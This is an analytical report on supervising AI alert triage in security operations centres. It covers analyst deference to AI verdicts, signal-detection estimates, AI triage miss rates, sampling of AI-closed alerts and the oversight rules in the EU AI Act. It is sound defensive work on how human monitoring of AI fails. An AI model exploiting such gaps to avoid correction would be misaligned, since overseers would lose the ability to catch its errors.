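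When the aware group worked through the whole queue, it took about as long as the control group but spent 53% more time on each malicious email. The table behind this figure has inconsistent units. It gives average times of 2.8 seconds for malicious emails and 1.8 for harmless ones, but 50.5 seconds for all emails, and an overall average can't be higher than both. The numbers make sense if the first two are minutes per email and the third is minutes for the whole queue, since five emails at 2.8 minutes and 20 at 1.8 add up to 50.

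### What the "not malicious" verdict changed

Analysts who saw a "not malicious" verdict caught fewer attacks and raised fewer false alarms, which suggests they applied a stricter criterion for calling an email malicious. Bono does not calculate sensitivity or criterion, but both can be estimated from the published percentages for the cleared emails.

| Cleared emails | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
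|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 83% | 35% | 1.34 | −0.28 |
| Aware group | 54% | 14% | 1.18 | +0.49 |

The stricter criterion accounts for roughly 23 of the 29 extra percentage points of missed attacks. If d′ had stayed at 1.34 while false alarms fell to 14%, the analysts would still have missed about 40% of the planted attacks. The small fall in d′ could easily be due to chance, because it is based on so few misses.

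These are group averages, which could hide large differences between analysts. Some may have copied every verdict while others ignored the AI completely. Each analyst was given only one planted miss, which is too few to tell.

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, provide a way to judge whether the new criterion was too strict. They explain that someone with a yes-or-no aid should use one criterion when the aid raises an alarm and a stricter one when it doesn't. Each criterion depends on how likely an attack is given the aid's output, and on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

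The aware group knew that 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were right, which makes the odds against an attack 19 to 1. The analysts earned four points for catching an attack and one for clearing a harmless email, so a miss cost four times as much as a false alarm. An ideal observer would therefore call a cleared email malicious only if the evidence was at least

19 / 4 = 4.75

times as likely to come from an attack as from a harmless email. On the usual assumption of normal curves with equal spread, the matching criterion is

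c = ln(4.75) / d′ = 1.56 / 1.34 ≈ +1.16

An observer with that criterion would miss about 69% of the planted attacks and wrongly flag 3% of the harmless emails. The aware analysts, whose criterion was +0.49, deferred less than their information and the points warranted. Their criterion would have been about right if a miss had lost them 11 times as many points as a false alarm. They may have brought a more cautious standard from their jobs, or doubted that the AI was as accurate as Bono told them.

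The scores also show that analysts, on average, deferred to the AI less than their financial incentives encouraged. A perfect analyst would earn 40 points, and one who copied every verdict would earn 35. The published percentages imply an average of about 33 for the aware group and 29 for the control group. Copying would also have been much faster, and pay depended on both speed and accuracy, with $85 for the top tenth and $35 for most people who made an honest attempt.

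People often adjust in the right direction but not far enough. Meyer and Kuchar review several experiments in which people gave too little weight to accurate aids, and the same people often gave too much weight to worthless ones. Psychologists call the underlying reluctance to shift one's criterion "sluggish beta", after beta, the symbol for the likelihood ratio at which a person starts to say yes.

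### When deference is a mistake

Researchers often count deference as an error whenever the AI turns out to be wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By that definition, every analyst who accepted a planted miss over-relied on the AI. But the ideal observer would also have accepted most of the planted misses, because an analyst can't know in advance which verdicts are wrong.

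*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) avoids this problem by separating two sources of loss. People can follow the AI too often or too seldom, and they can fail to tell when it is right and when it is wrong. We can roughly separate the two for the cleared emails in Microsoft's trial. The aware analysts earned about 4.5 points fewer than a perfect judge would have. Anyone with a d′ of 1.34 would lose around 3.4 of those points even with the best possible criterion. The analysts lost only about 1.1 through how they used the verdicts, mainly by disagreeing with the AI too often.

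Their overall results fit Meyer and Kuchar's warning that adding a person to an accurate aid can make performance worse than the aid's alone. Across all 25 emails, d′ was about 1.3 for the control group, 1.9 for the aware group and 2.5 for the AI alone, including its planted errors. The best possible combination of analyst and AI would have reached only about 2.6 by Meyer and Kuchar's formula. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a simple model to show that taking more advice improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can harm them when the person is more accurate.

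Deferring to the AI was sound under the trial's rules, but it can be a mistake in a SOC. The most obvious difference is that a miss may do much more harm there. If a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and 5% of cleared emails were still malicious, the best criterion would be about −1.2. Analysts using it would report most of the harmless emails too, and the aware group's criterion would be far too strict.

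An average error rate can also mislead analysts. The AI may be right about 95% of the emails it clears overall but wrong about nearly all of those that use a new technique. Attackers have good reason to look for such a technique and keep using it. Analysts who rely on the average will then defer in the cases where the AI is least reliable.

Real misses may also be harder for people to recognise than planted ones. Bono made the planted misses from malicious emails that the AI had classified correctly, and control analysts caught them about as often as the other attacks. An email that the AI actually misclassifies may look harmless to a person as well. Meyer and Kuchar's formula assumes that the person and the aid make errors independently, but they point out that a person adds less when both rely on the same information.

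Whether to show analysts the AI's verdicts also depends on what the manager needs the analysts to do. Showing the verdicts improved decisions across the whole queue, since the aware group caught almost the same share of all attacks as the control group (81% versus 82%) and raised fewer than half as many false alarms. But it also nearly tripled analysts' failures to catch attacks the AI had missed, which matters if the SOC is counting on them to do that. Bono takes this as a reason not to have analysts review cleared emails at all.

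Even with a well-chosen criterion, analysts would miss many of the attacks in the example SOC's cleared pile. At the ratio of about 3 worked out earlier for cleared alerts, an analyst with the control group's d′ of 1.34 would miss 55% of them, and one with a d′ of 2.6, like the fresh analyst in the earlier example, would miss 19%. Telling analysts to trust the AI less would only change their criterion. To catch more of these attacks without many more false alarms, they need better evidence or more skill at reading it.

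### Checking the wrong things with confidence

Analysts may also check an AI's work and still miss an error. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this in people supervising an AI that writes software. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that an automatic check detected, and in two it contained a "silent defect", an error that the check did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

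Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with available results. In 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their results halfway through did not noticeably lower their confidence, although the share of defects they fixed rose afterwards from 28% to 51%.

Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 misses, so laziness doesn't explain most of them. In 23 cases the checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to review its own work. In another five, participants tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there, and in five more they produced evidence that exposed the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

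In one task, the agent had to write a program to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In the AnyDesk case, rereading the AI's summary is a generic check, while comparing the connection time with the help desk's records could expose the error. An assessor who counts the pages an analyst opened would not be able to tell which check the analyst had made.

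An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence, but it fits Parasuraman and colleagues' finding that people monitor a system better when its reliability varies.

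The experiment had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show how many of the misses were due to deference. Some defects were hard to find, and success rates for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced Python programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This is a reason to expect analysts who can investigate an alert themselves to supervise the AI better than those who only know the tool well.

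### Other experiments on security decisions

Most of the practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) preferred AI that assists with incident analysis to AI that automates it. How well such assistance works depends on how analysts respond to the AI's advice, and there is little experimental evidence on this. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) says that few studies have examined how trust signals, such as an AI's stated confidence, affect analysts' decisions to escalate. Two small experiments used less experienced people.

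In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 34 people judge emails and 24 judge records of network traffic, both alone and with a language model's help. Everyone worked alone first, except some of the email group, who started with the model. None of the network group were professional analysts. They caught 59% of intrusions alone and 75% with the model's help.

The researchers also counted how people responded to the AI's advice:

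| Response to the AI | Emails | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a wrong answer after good advice | 14 | 14 |
| Kept a wrong answer despite good advice | 8 | 6 |
| Gave up a right answer after bad advice | 3 | 5 |

People ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice, as one would expect from sluggish beta. But the AI gave far more good advice than bad, so people had fewer chances to be misled. The counts therefore don't show that people were good at spotting its errors. In the email task, people were more likely to follow the AI when it sounded certain, even when it was wrong. The study used Llama 2 and GPT-4, which are much weaker than current models. People who supervise a better AI will see fewer errors and may check it less.

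For *LLMs in Cybersecurity* (2025), Pekaric, Zech and Mattson ran focus groups with 21 master's students who had some background in security. Ten of the students had access to a language model. They generally did better than the others on easy and medium tasks, such as recognising phishing and choosing how to respond to an incident, but several of them chose the wrong answer to one hard question about defence strategies.

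Their answers were also more alike. When asked to match four defences to four threats, all ten students with AI gave the same answer for two of the defences, while the students without it spread their answers across all four threats. The groups were small and differed in age, and discussion within each group may have made answers more similar. Still, two analysts who consult the same AI may make the same mistake, so a second opinion on a cleared alert is worth less when both have read the AI's verdict first.

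## Deciding which alerts the AI closes and which a person sees

Examining all 2,900 cleared alerts at 10 minutes each would take 483 hours a day, and the analysts in the example SOC have 40 hours. Most cleared alerts will therefore close without a proper examination, regardless of the SOC's written policy. A manager can still choose which alerts analysts examine and whether they see the AI's verdict first.

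It makes sense to decide this for whole types of alert, since nobody can measure an error rate on a single one. Four questions settle most cases:

- What would a miss cost? An intruder with an administrator's account can do far more harm than unwanted advertising software on one laptop.
- How often does the AI miss attacks of this type? Its average over all alerts can hide a type on which it does badly.
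- Can someone undo the action? A SOC can reconnect an isolated laptop in minutes. It can also reopen a closed alert, but it can't take back the data that an intruder copied in the meantime.
- Does a person have evidence that the AI lacks? The help desk may remember an AnyDesk session that nobody recorded.

For the example SOC, the answers might lead to a division like this one.

| Type of alert | Main consideration | Who decides |
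|---|---|---|
| AnyDesk at the customer that uses it | Common, and the AI has a long record of few misses | The AI closes it, and people examine a sample |
| AnyDesk at the customer that uses a rival product | The help desk may know more than the logs show | The AI gathers evidence and a person decides |
| New administrator account | A miss would be extremely costly | A person, whatever the AI's verdict |
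| Malicious software spreading from a laptop | Delay is costly and isolation is easy to undo | The AI isolates the laptop, and a person reviews it afterwards |

### How much of the task to automate

Automation can take over four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In triage, these are searching the logs, judging whether the alert is malicious, deciding whether to close it, and closing it. Each stage can also be automated to different degrees. When choosing an action, an AI might offer an analyst several options, act unless the analyst objects, or act without asking.

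A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that people with more automation tended to perform better in normal operation but worse after a breakdown (average rank correlations of +0.51 and −0.34). In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for "degree of automation"), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. People with more automation also tended to know less about what was going on.

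The harm seemed greatest when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. Among experiments that crossed that line, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of them measured such performance. In a SOC, the line would fall between an AI that summarises the evidence and one that recommends closing the alert, though two experiments are a weak basis for drawing it there.

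It is also unclear whether the effect appears outside the laboratory. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), by Jamieson and Skraaning, tested it with expert operators in a nuclear power plant simulator and found no support for it. Wickens and colleagues reply that the simulated failure was a stuck valve in the plant, and that the automation itself kept working. They add that each condition had only eight crews, and that the operators' own ratings fit the effect. They accept that the question remains open for complex work.

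The same distinction matters in a SOC. An attack that occurs while the AI is working properly resembles the stuck valve, and more automation may well help. An AI outage is closer to the breakdowns in the meta-analysis, where people had to resume the task by hand. A wrongly cleared alert differs from both because analysts get no sign that anything has failed.

### Whether people should examine cleared alerts at all

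Some argue that the AI should close the alerts it judges harmless, with no human review, because reviewers add little. They point to Microsoft's phishing trial, where analysts missed nearly half of the attacks that had been wrongly cleared. Others reply that those analysts reviewed poorly because they had seen the AI's verdict, and that the control group, which had not seen it, missed far fewer.

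Both sides are partly right, as the trial's rates show when we apply them to 100 cleared alerts that include one attack.

| | Verdict hidden | Verdict shown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching the attack | 83% | 54% |
| False escalations | 35 | 14 |

These rates come from phishing emails, and analysts spent about two minutes on each. With 10 minutes and a full set of logs, they would probably raise fewer false alarms. The order of the emails may explain part of the difference between the columns.

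Hiding the verdict catches more attacks, but it doesn't make a full review affordable. Across all 2,900 cleared alerts, analysts would make about 1,000 false escalations for an 83% chance of catching one attack. The staff time needed to catch one missed attack is roughly

(t + f × e) / (p × h)

where t is the time per examination, e the time it takes to dismiss a false escalation, f the analyst's false-alarm rate, h the hit rate, and p the share of cleared alerts that are attacks. Suppose a false escalation takes an hour of a tier 2 analyst's time. With the verdict hidden, each examination then costs 31 minutes on average, and catching one attack takes about 1,800 hours. With the verdict shown, it takes about 1,650 hours if analysts still spend 10 minutes on each alert. Showing the verdict saves little per attack caught, because analysts miss more of them.

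The result depends heavily on p. If 1 in 100 cleared alerts of a given type is an attack, catching one attack with the verdict hidden takes about 60 hours. That may be worth the time if the attack would otherwise leave an intruder with an administrator's account, but not if it would leave only advertising software.

Speed is another argument against reviewing every alert. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that AI agents act and produce output faster than people can meaningfully review. The example AI clears an alert every 30 seconds, day and night, so keeping up would take 20 analysts on duty at all times. Mitchell and colleagues also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them, and argue that long use of AI wears down the critical thinking that oversight requires.

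Much of Mitchell and colleagues' evidence on agents comes from programmers who supervise coding tools, and some of it is self-reported. It may apply to SOCs, but it doesn't establish how quickly analysts' skills would decline. Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to design the work around what people can attend to, but they don't conclude that people should stop overseeing agents.

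The cost calculation leaves out one reason to examine cleared alerts, which is that the SOC doesn't know p if nobody looks at them. The AI's miss rate could double after a software update, or after attackers find a technique that it reliably clears, and the analysts would see no sign of it in their queue. Examining a random sample is therefore worthwhile even when it is unlikely to catch an attack that day.

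On these numbers, the AI should close most cleared alerts without a person seeing them. People should examine the types for which a miss would do enough harm to justify the search, plus a random sample of the rest, and the SOC should hide the AI's verdict in both cases. After the 100 flagged alerts, the example SOC has 140 examinations left each day. It might use 90 on the high-harm types and 50 on the sample. At the phishing trial's false-alarm rate, those 140 would produce 49 needless escalations a day, which could overwhelm tier 2. A SOC should therefore measure its own analysts' false-alarm rate before it decides how many cleared alerts they examine.

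### How accurate AI triage is

Published tests of AI triage report miss rates from 0% to 100%, and much of the difference comes from the procedure around the model. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* describes a test in which researchers from the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment gave four language models an alert and a summary of the network logs. None of the models ever recognised the attack, which consisted of probes, password guessing and an attempt to break into a web server.

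The researchers then put the same models into a fixed procedure. One model chose from a small set of database searches, another summarised the results, and a third gave a verdict or sent the case back for more evidence. On average, the models now recognised the attack 93% of the time.

Current models may need less structure, because the ones tested are old. Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024 and the newest, GPT-5 mini, from August 2025. The test also covered only one attack. GPT-5 mini labeled every harmless case uncertain, so a SOC that used it this way would have to send every false alarm to a person.

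Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, ran a larger test with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. They replayed four days of logs from a simulated company network and had the model investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. The model could search the logs. They tried five common ways of organising its work, such as answering after a few searches, taking a majority vote across several investigations, or having the model review its own verdict. These methods missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts.

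Having the model review its own verdicts made them worse. With one method, the review corrected 25 wrong verdicts but changed 132 right ones to wrong ones. With a method called ReAct, in which each search result guides the next step, the model dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing and 30% when they returned something. An empty search may only mean that the model looked in the wrong place. Four of the five methods also made fewer successful searches before closing an alert than before escalating one, although an escalated alert gets another examination and a closed one may not.

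Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that requires more evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. One agent investigates and reaches a verdict, another challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. The third agent may close an alert only if there is positive evidence that the alert is harmless or if the search was thorough enough. The system missed 3% of the attack alerts and sent 18% of all alerts to analysts.

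That result is less impressive than it looks, because two detection rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A simple script that escalated every alert from those two rules would have missed only five attack alerts, compared with the system's seven, and raised no false alarms. The system missed four of the five alerts from the rarer phases of the attack, including one of the two from the phase in which the attacker gained higher privileges. Five alerts are too few to give a reliable miss rate, but a miss at that phase could be very damaging. In a second simulated network with more varied attacks, the system caught 19 of 20 attack alerts.

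The test also suggests that a second AI investigation could replace some human review. None of the five original methods escalated more than 60% of the attack alerts. A SOC that escalated an alert whenever any of the five did would have sent analysts 88% of the attack alerts and 14% of the harmless ones. The corresponding figures for people who judged whether emails were phishing without seeing the verdict were 83% and 35%. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but a SOC could test both kinds of review on its own alerts.

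Miss rates can differ greatly between types of alert, even with the same model. Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, used DeepSeek-V3.2 to triage real alerts from a large company's SOC. Their system revises its own written instructions until it misses no threats among 100 past alerts of one type. If it can't reach that standard, people keep triaging that type. The table gives its average results on 150 later alerts of each type. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy figures.

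| Type of alert | Threats among the 150 | Threats caught | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 100% | 34% |
| Suspicious programs running on a machine | 60 | 81% | 76% |
| Theft of password data | 19 | 100% | 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 100% | 98% |

The system missed about a fifth of the threats among suspicious programs, despite a perfect record on the 100 earlier alerts. A manager could reasonably have people review alerts of that type and let the AI close some of the others. But the perfect score in the last row is based on only five threats, and a system that missed a third of such threats would still catch five in a row about one time in eight. Chen and colleagues treated the analysts' past decisions as correct, so an attack that the analysts had dismissed would count as harmless.

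False alarms also limit what a SOC can hand over. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) reports a false-positive rate of 14% for a team of specialised AI agents, compared with 25% for a single agent with the same tools. If 14% is the share of harmless alerts that the team flags, it would flag about 425 of them a day in the example SOC, where the analysts can examine only 240 alerts in total.

### Automatic closure at work

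The security company Sophos has published results from live use of a system that predicts from analysts' past decisions whether they would investigate an alert (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025, *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*). The system uses gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, rather than a language model. Over six months, it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them.

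Sophos checks what the AI misses by sending people a sample of the alerts it would have closed. The sample covers every category of alert, so rare kinds are checked as well as common ones. From this sample, Turcotte and colleagues estimate a miss rate of 1.36%, or less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week.

In all but two of those misses, the attack was not hidden, because the same incident set off other alerts that the system passed on correctly. An assessor should therefore count missed incidents as well as missed alerts. The two exceptions resulted from alerts that analysts had mislabelled, which is a risk for any system that learns from past triage.

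The 1.36% could still be too low. Sophos's interface shows analysts a threat score with the main reasons for it, and a low score could influence the people checking the sample, as a "not malicious" verdict influenced the analysts in Microsoft's trial. A SOC that copies this design should hide the score until the analyst has decided.

*How we built this* (Chen, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement at the security company Expel for alerts about user accounts. The system closes alerts it classifies as benign, and analysts examine a random subset of them. Alerts that meet certain critical conditions always go to a person, even when the model classifies them as benign. This rule puts the possible harm from a miss ahead of the model's confidence, which is sensible because a model can be confident and wrong. Chen and colleagues give no miss rate, so it is hard to tell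 how well the safeguards work.

Microsoft's own monitoring service is more cautious. Its AI classifies half of the service's false or harmless incidents as noise, but analysts still check everything with that label (ShailyGoel, 2025, *How Microsoft Defender Experts uses AI to cut through the noise*). The company reports 100% precision, but if the analysts know which incidents carry the label, that figure partly measures their willingness to agree with it.

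### What the rules ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues, these people must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override or reverse it.

Most AI triage agents probably fall outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The Act treats safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. Recitals guide how courts read a law but aren't binding by themselves. A tool with a wider purpose, such as one that also evaluates employees' behaviour, might still qualify as high-risk. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so a SOC with such a tool should check which date now applies.

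People can oversee an AI without reading every alert. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which people monitor the AI over many cases and retrain or redesign it. It also describes a compliance layer, which enforces regulations and contracts. In a SOC, an analyst who examines a cleared alert provides real-time oversight, and a manager who tracks the AI's miss rate for each type of alert provides systemic oversight. An AI that closes alerts unseen can still have systemic oversight, but it has little real-time oversight.

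Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to do so. An analyst who has to approve 2,900 closures a day is in that position. An assessor could ask who has the authority to stop the AI from closing a type of alert, and what miss rate would lead them to do so.

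## Keeping the number of alerts within what people can handle

The AI in the example SOC wrongly flags about 3% of the harmless alerts it reads. If the detection tools raised twice as many harmless alerts, analysts would get about twice as many false alarms, and a sample of the same size would cover half as large a share of the cleared alerts. The SOC therefore still needs to limit alerts at the source, even when the AI reads them first.

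### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the SOC's detection tools examine a million events a day, such as logins and network connections, and 10 of those events are attacks. If the tools raise an alert on 0.3% of the harmless events, they produce about 3,000 false alerts a day. Even if they catch all 10 attacks, only about one alert in 300 is real.

More generally, let p be the share of events that are attacks, h the tools' hit rate and f their false-alarm rate. The share of alerts that are real is

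(p × h) / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

For at least half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate f can be no higher than about p × h, the share of events that are attacks times the hit rate. With 10 attacks among a million events a day and a perfect hit rate, that limit is 0.001%, or 10 false alerts a day. Raising the hit rate helps much less than reducing false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, raising the hit rate from 70% to 100% increases the share of alerts that are real from 0.23% to 0.33%. Then cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.03% increases it to about 3%.

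The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result without considering how rare the condition is. Axelsson (1999) applied this idea to security tools in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. If a detector caught every trace and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alerts would be correct. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be correct. Axelsson doubted that real tools could keep false alarms to one in 100,000 harmless records and still catch even half of the intrusions.

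The same arithmetic applies to the AI's verdicts. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3% to 0.3% for half of the alerts it flags to be real.

### What analysts report

A lead analyst told Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives." Their paper, *99% False Positives*, reports a survey of 20 SOC staff and interviews with 21. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and two disagreed.

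In the interviews, analysts attributed most false positives to "benign triggers", or correct detections of permitted activity. Others came from crude rules. One customer sold drop tables, apparently a kind of folding furniture, and every sale set off an alert because "drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database. Poor communication caused still others. One team investigated a surge of strange network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool nobody had told them about.

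Yang and colleagues measured the alert load at a nine-person SOC that monitors a research computing centre. One network tool raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Benign triggers made up 49% of them and failed attack attempts at least 27%. So in roughly three quarters of cases, the tool had detected something real that did no damage. Someone who knows what the organisation permits could remove many of those alerts, but a more accurate detector wouldn't remove them.

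Surveys disagree about how many alerts people leave unexamined:

- Kohgadai reports an average of 28% and a median of 22%.
- A SANS survey from 2025, cited by Fuchs, put the share at nearly half.
- Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* reports 63%, from a survey of 1,450 security professionals by the security company Vectra AI.
- TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) also implies 63%, from a Ponemon Institute survey in which the average organisation had 4,330 alerts a day and seven people to handle them.

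Companies that sell AI for security paid for at least three of these surveys or reports, and respondents may have understood "investigate" differently. In the Ponemon figures, seven people investigate about 1,600 alerts a day. Working entirely by hand in eight-hour shifts, they would have about two minutes per alert. Still, even by the lowest figures, more than a fifth of alerts go unexamined, and 60% of Kohgadai's respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved to matter.

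An older survey seems to suggest that monitoring itself is unproductive. In 2017, the Cyentia Institute asked 160 SOC staff for its *Voice of the Analyst Study* when they had last caught or stopped an intruder. Of those who spent more time than average on monitoring and triage, 51% had caught or stopped one within the past few weeks, the lowest figure for any of 12 activities. The figure was 89% for those who spent more time than average on forensic work.

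This doesn't show that monitoring makes people worse at catching intruders. Forensic analysts usually start work after somebody has found signs of trouble, while people who do triage pass suspicious alerts to colleagues, who then catch the intruder, and some triage staff never hear how the case ended. People with a wider range of duties also tended to have more experience. The company that commissioned the survey sold software to automate monitoring, so it had an interest in this result.

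### Whether false alarms weaken the response to real ones

People who get many false alarms may stop responding to real ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Security staff use the broader term "alert fatigue" for becoming less attentive or responsive under a constant load of alerts. Axelsson believed, but did not test, that operators would quickly learn to ignore all of a detector's alarms if most were false.

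James Bliss and colleagues tested a similar idea in a laboratory in 1995. Their volunteers worked on another task while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About nine in ten people matched their response rate to the share of real alarms, so they ignored most alarms when only a quarter were real. Matching would be disastrous in triage. An analyst who opened 9 of the 100 flagged alerts at random, because 9% are real, would on average find fewer than one of the nine attacks. (Analysts can usually do better than random, since an alert's title already tells them something.)

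Hospitals have a similar problem. Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in a San Francisco hospital's intensive care units for a month, and reported in 2014 that each bed produced 187 audible alarms a day. Of the nearly 13,000 heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 89% were false. In 2015, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues reported from video of nurses at a children's hospital that the nurses responded more slowly when, in the previous two hours, they had been exposed to more alarms that needed no action. That fits the cry-wolf effect, but those nurses may also have been busier, or have learned that a particular patient's monitor was unreliable.

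In 2009, Christopher Wickens and colleagues analysed 495 automatic warnings that air traffic controllers received about aircraft getting too close to each other. Nearly half were false, yet controllers at centres with more false warnings were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to miss them. The controllers could watch the aircraft themselves, and had often acted before the warning came. False alarms may therefore do less harm when people have a quick, independent way to check them. An analyst with good access to the logs is closer to the controllers' position than one who sees only an alert's title and severity.

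There is little evidence from SOCs on whether false alarms wear down analysts' judgement, and Ndichu and colleagues cite interviews and practitioners' reports rather than measurements. But removing harmless alerts should help whether or not the cry-wolf effect occurs in triage, because the prevalence effect makes rare attacks harder to find even for analysts who open every alert.

### The alarms at Target

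In 2013, attackers installed malware on the network of Target, an American retailer, and stole about 40 million customer card numbers. Alahmadi and colleagues report that a $1.6 million detection tool raised an alarm about the malware. Target's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. Staff of the US Senate's commerce committee reviewed the breach in March 2014 and concluded that Target appeared to have missed several automated warnings.

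Target later said its team had evaluated the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up. If so, people looked at the alarm and misjudged it, rather than missing it in a long queue. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest the team may have been sceptical of the new tool's alarms. That is plausible, but the Senate staff relied largely on press reports, and the public record doesn't establish what the analysts were thinking.

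The tool could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is common, because SOCs that see many false alarms fear that automatic action would disrupt the business.

### Retiring and tuning rules

The most direct way to reduce alerts is to retire detection rules that never find anything, or tune them to fire less often. At the customer that uses AnyDesk every day, the SOC could change the rule to fire only when somebody connects from outside the help desk's network.

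Suppose tuning removes 1,000 of the example SOC's harmless alerts a day. If the AI wrongly flagged 3% of those, as it does on average, analysts would review about 30 fewer false alarms a day and save five hours. The share of flagged alerts that are real attacks would rise from 9% to 13%. The saving would be smaller if the removed alerts were easier than average for the AI to clear. A manager should therefore start with the rules that produce the most wrongly flagged alerts, which may not be the rules that fire most often.

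Tuning a rule can hide attacks that only the old version would have detected. Even if a rule has fired 300 times without finding an attack, as many as 1 in 100 of its alerts could still be real, at the 95% confidence level. Before changing a rule, the SOC can check whether the new version would still have fired in past incidents. Afterwards, it can keep the old version running silently and have people examine a sample of the alerts that only the old version raises.

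A SOC should also count the attacks it learns about in other ways, such as from employees, because a low number of alerts is weak evidence by itself that there are few attacks. The SOC that Yang and colleagues studied had an enormous number of network alerts, but they could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks.

A lack of staff to investigate a rule's alerts is the wrong reason to turn the rule off, but 40% of respondents in Kohgadai's survey had done so for that reason or said they might. Turning off the rule removes its alerts from the count of unexamined alerts, so the SOC appears to be coping better than it is.

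### Grouping related alerts

One attack can set off hundreds of alerts. In November 2021, an intruder broke into a database server at the research centre that Yang and colleagues studied, then used it to scan other machines and guess passwords. The monitoring tool raised about 1,100 alerts, of which 1,069 concerned attempts to log in to websites. Examining all the alerts one by one, at 10 minutes each, would take over 180 hours. An analyst who saw them as a single case could have recognised the problem from a handful of them.

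One of the best results for grouping alerts comes from DeepCASE, a system that clusters similar sequences of events so that analysts can judge a whole cluster at once. Ndichu and colleagues report that it cut the workload by about 90% and underestimated the risk in less than 0.001% of cases. That test used real company data, but much of the research on reconstructing attacks from related alerts does not. Nine of the 11 representative studies in the survey used the same family of datasets from a US defence research programme, so good results in those studies may not carry over to an ordinary office network.

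Grouping alerts can hide a real attack inside a harmless case. If the SOC groups all AnyDesk alerts from one laptop, an intruder's connection may end up in the same case as the help desk's sessions, and an analyst who recognises the help desk closes them all. The SOC can estimate how often this happens by checking every alert in a sample of closed cases. It should also track how many alerts join a case after an analyst has closed it, since those alerts may go unread.

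### Ranking the queue

Ranking keeps every alert but determines which ones analysts reach before they run out of time. If they can examine 240 a day, an attack ranked 241st goes unexamined.

Many tools rank alerts by severity, which usually reflects how dangerous that type of activity is. Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you* reports that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began with alerts rated low-severity or informational, and nearly 2% on laptops, servers and other endpoints. In the example SOC, which has 10 attacks a day, 1% would be about 37 attacks a year. Intezer, which sells tools for investigating every alert, presents this as a reason to do so. But about 99% of confirmed incidents began with a higher rating, so severity is a reasonable place to start.

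Combining several weak signals can work better than using any one rating. Roelofs (2024) describes a model that did this at a company with more than 50,000 employees and found all 592 known attacks with two false positives. But such a test leaves out attacks that nobody has identified, which are the ones a poor ranking would be most likely to hide.

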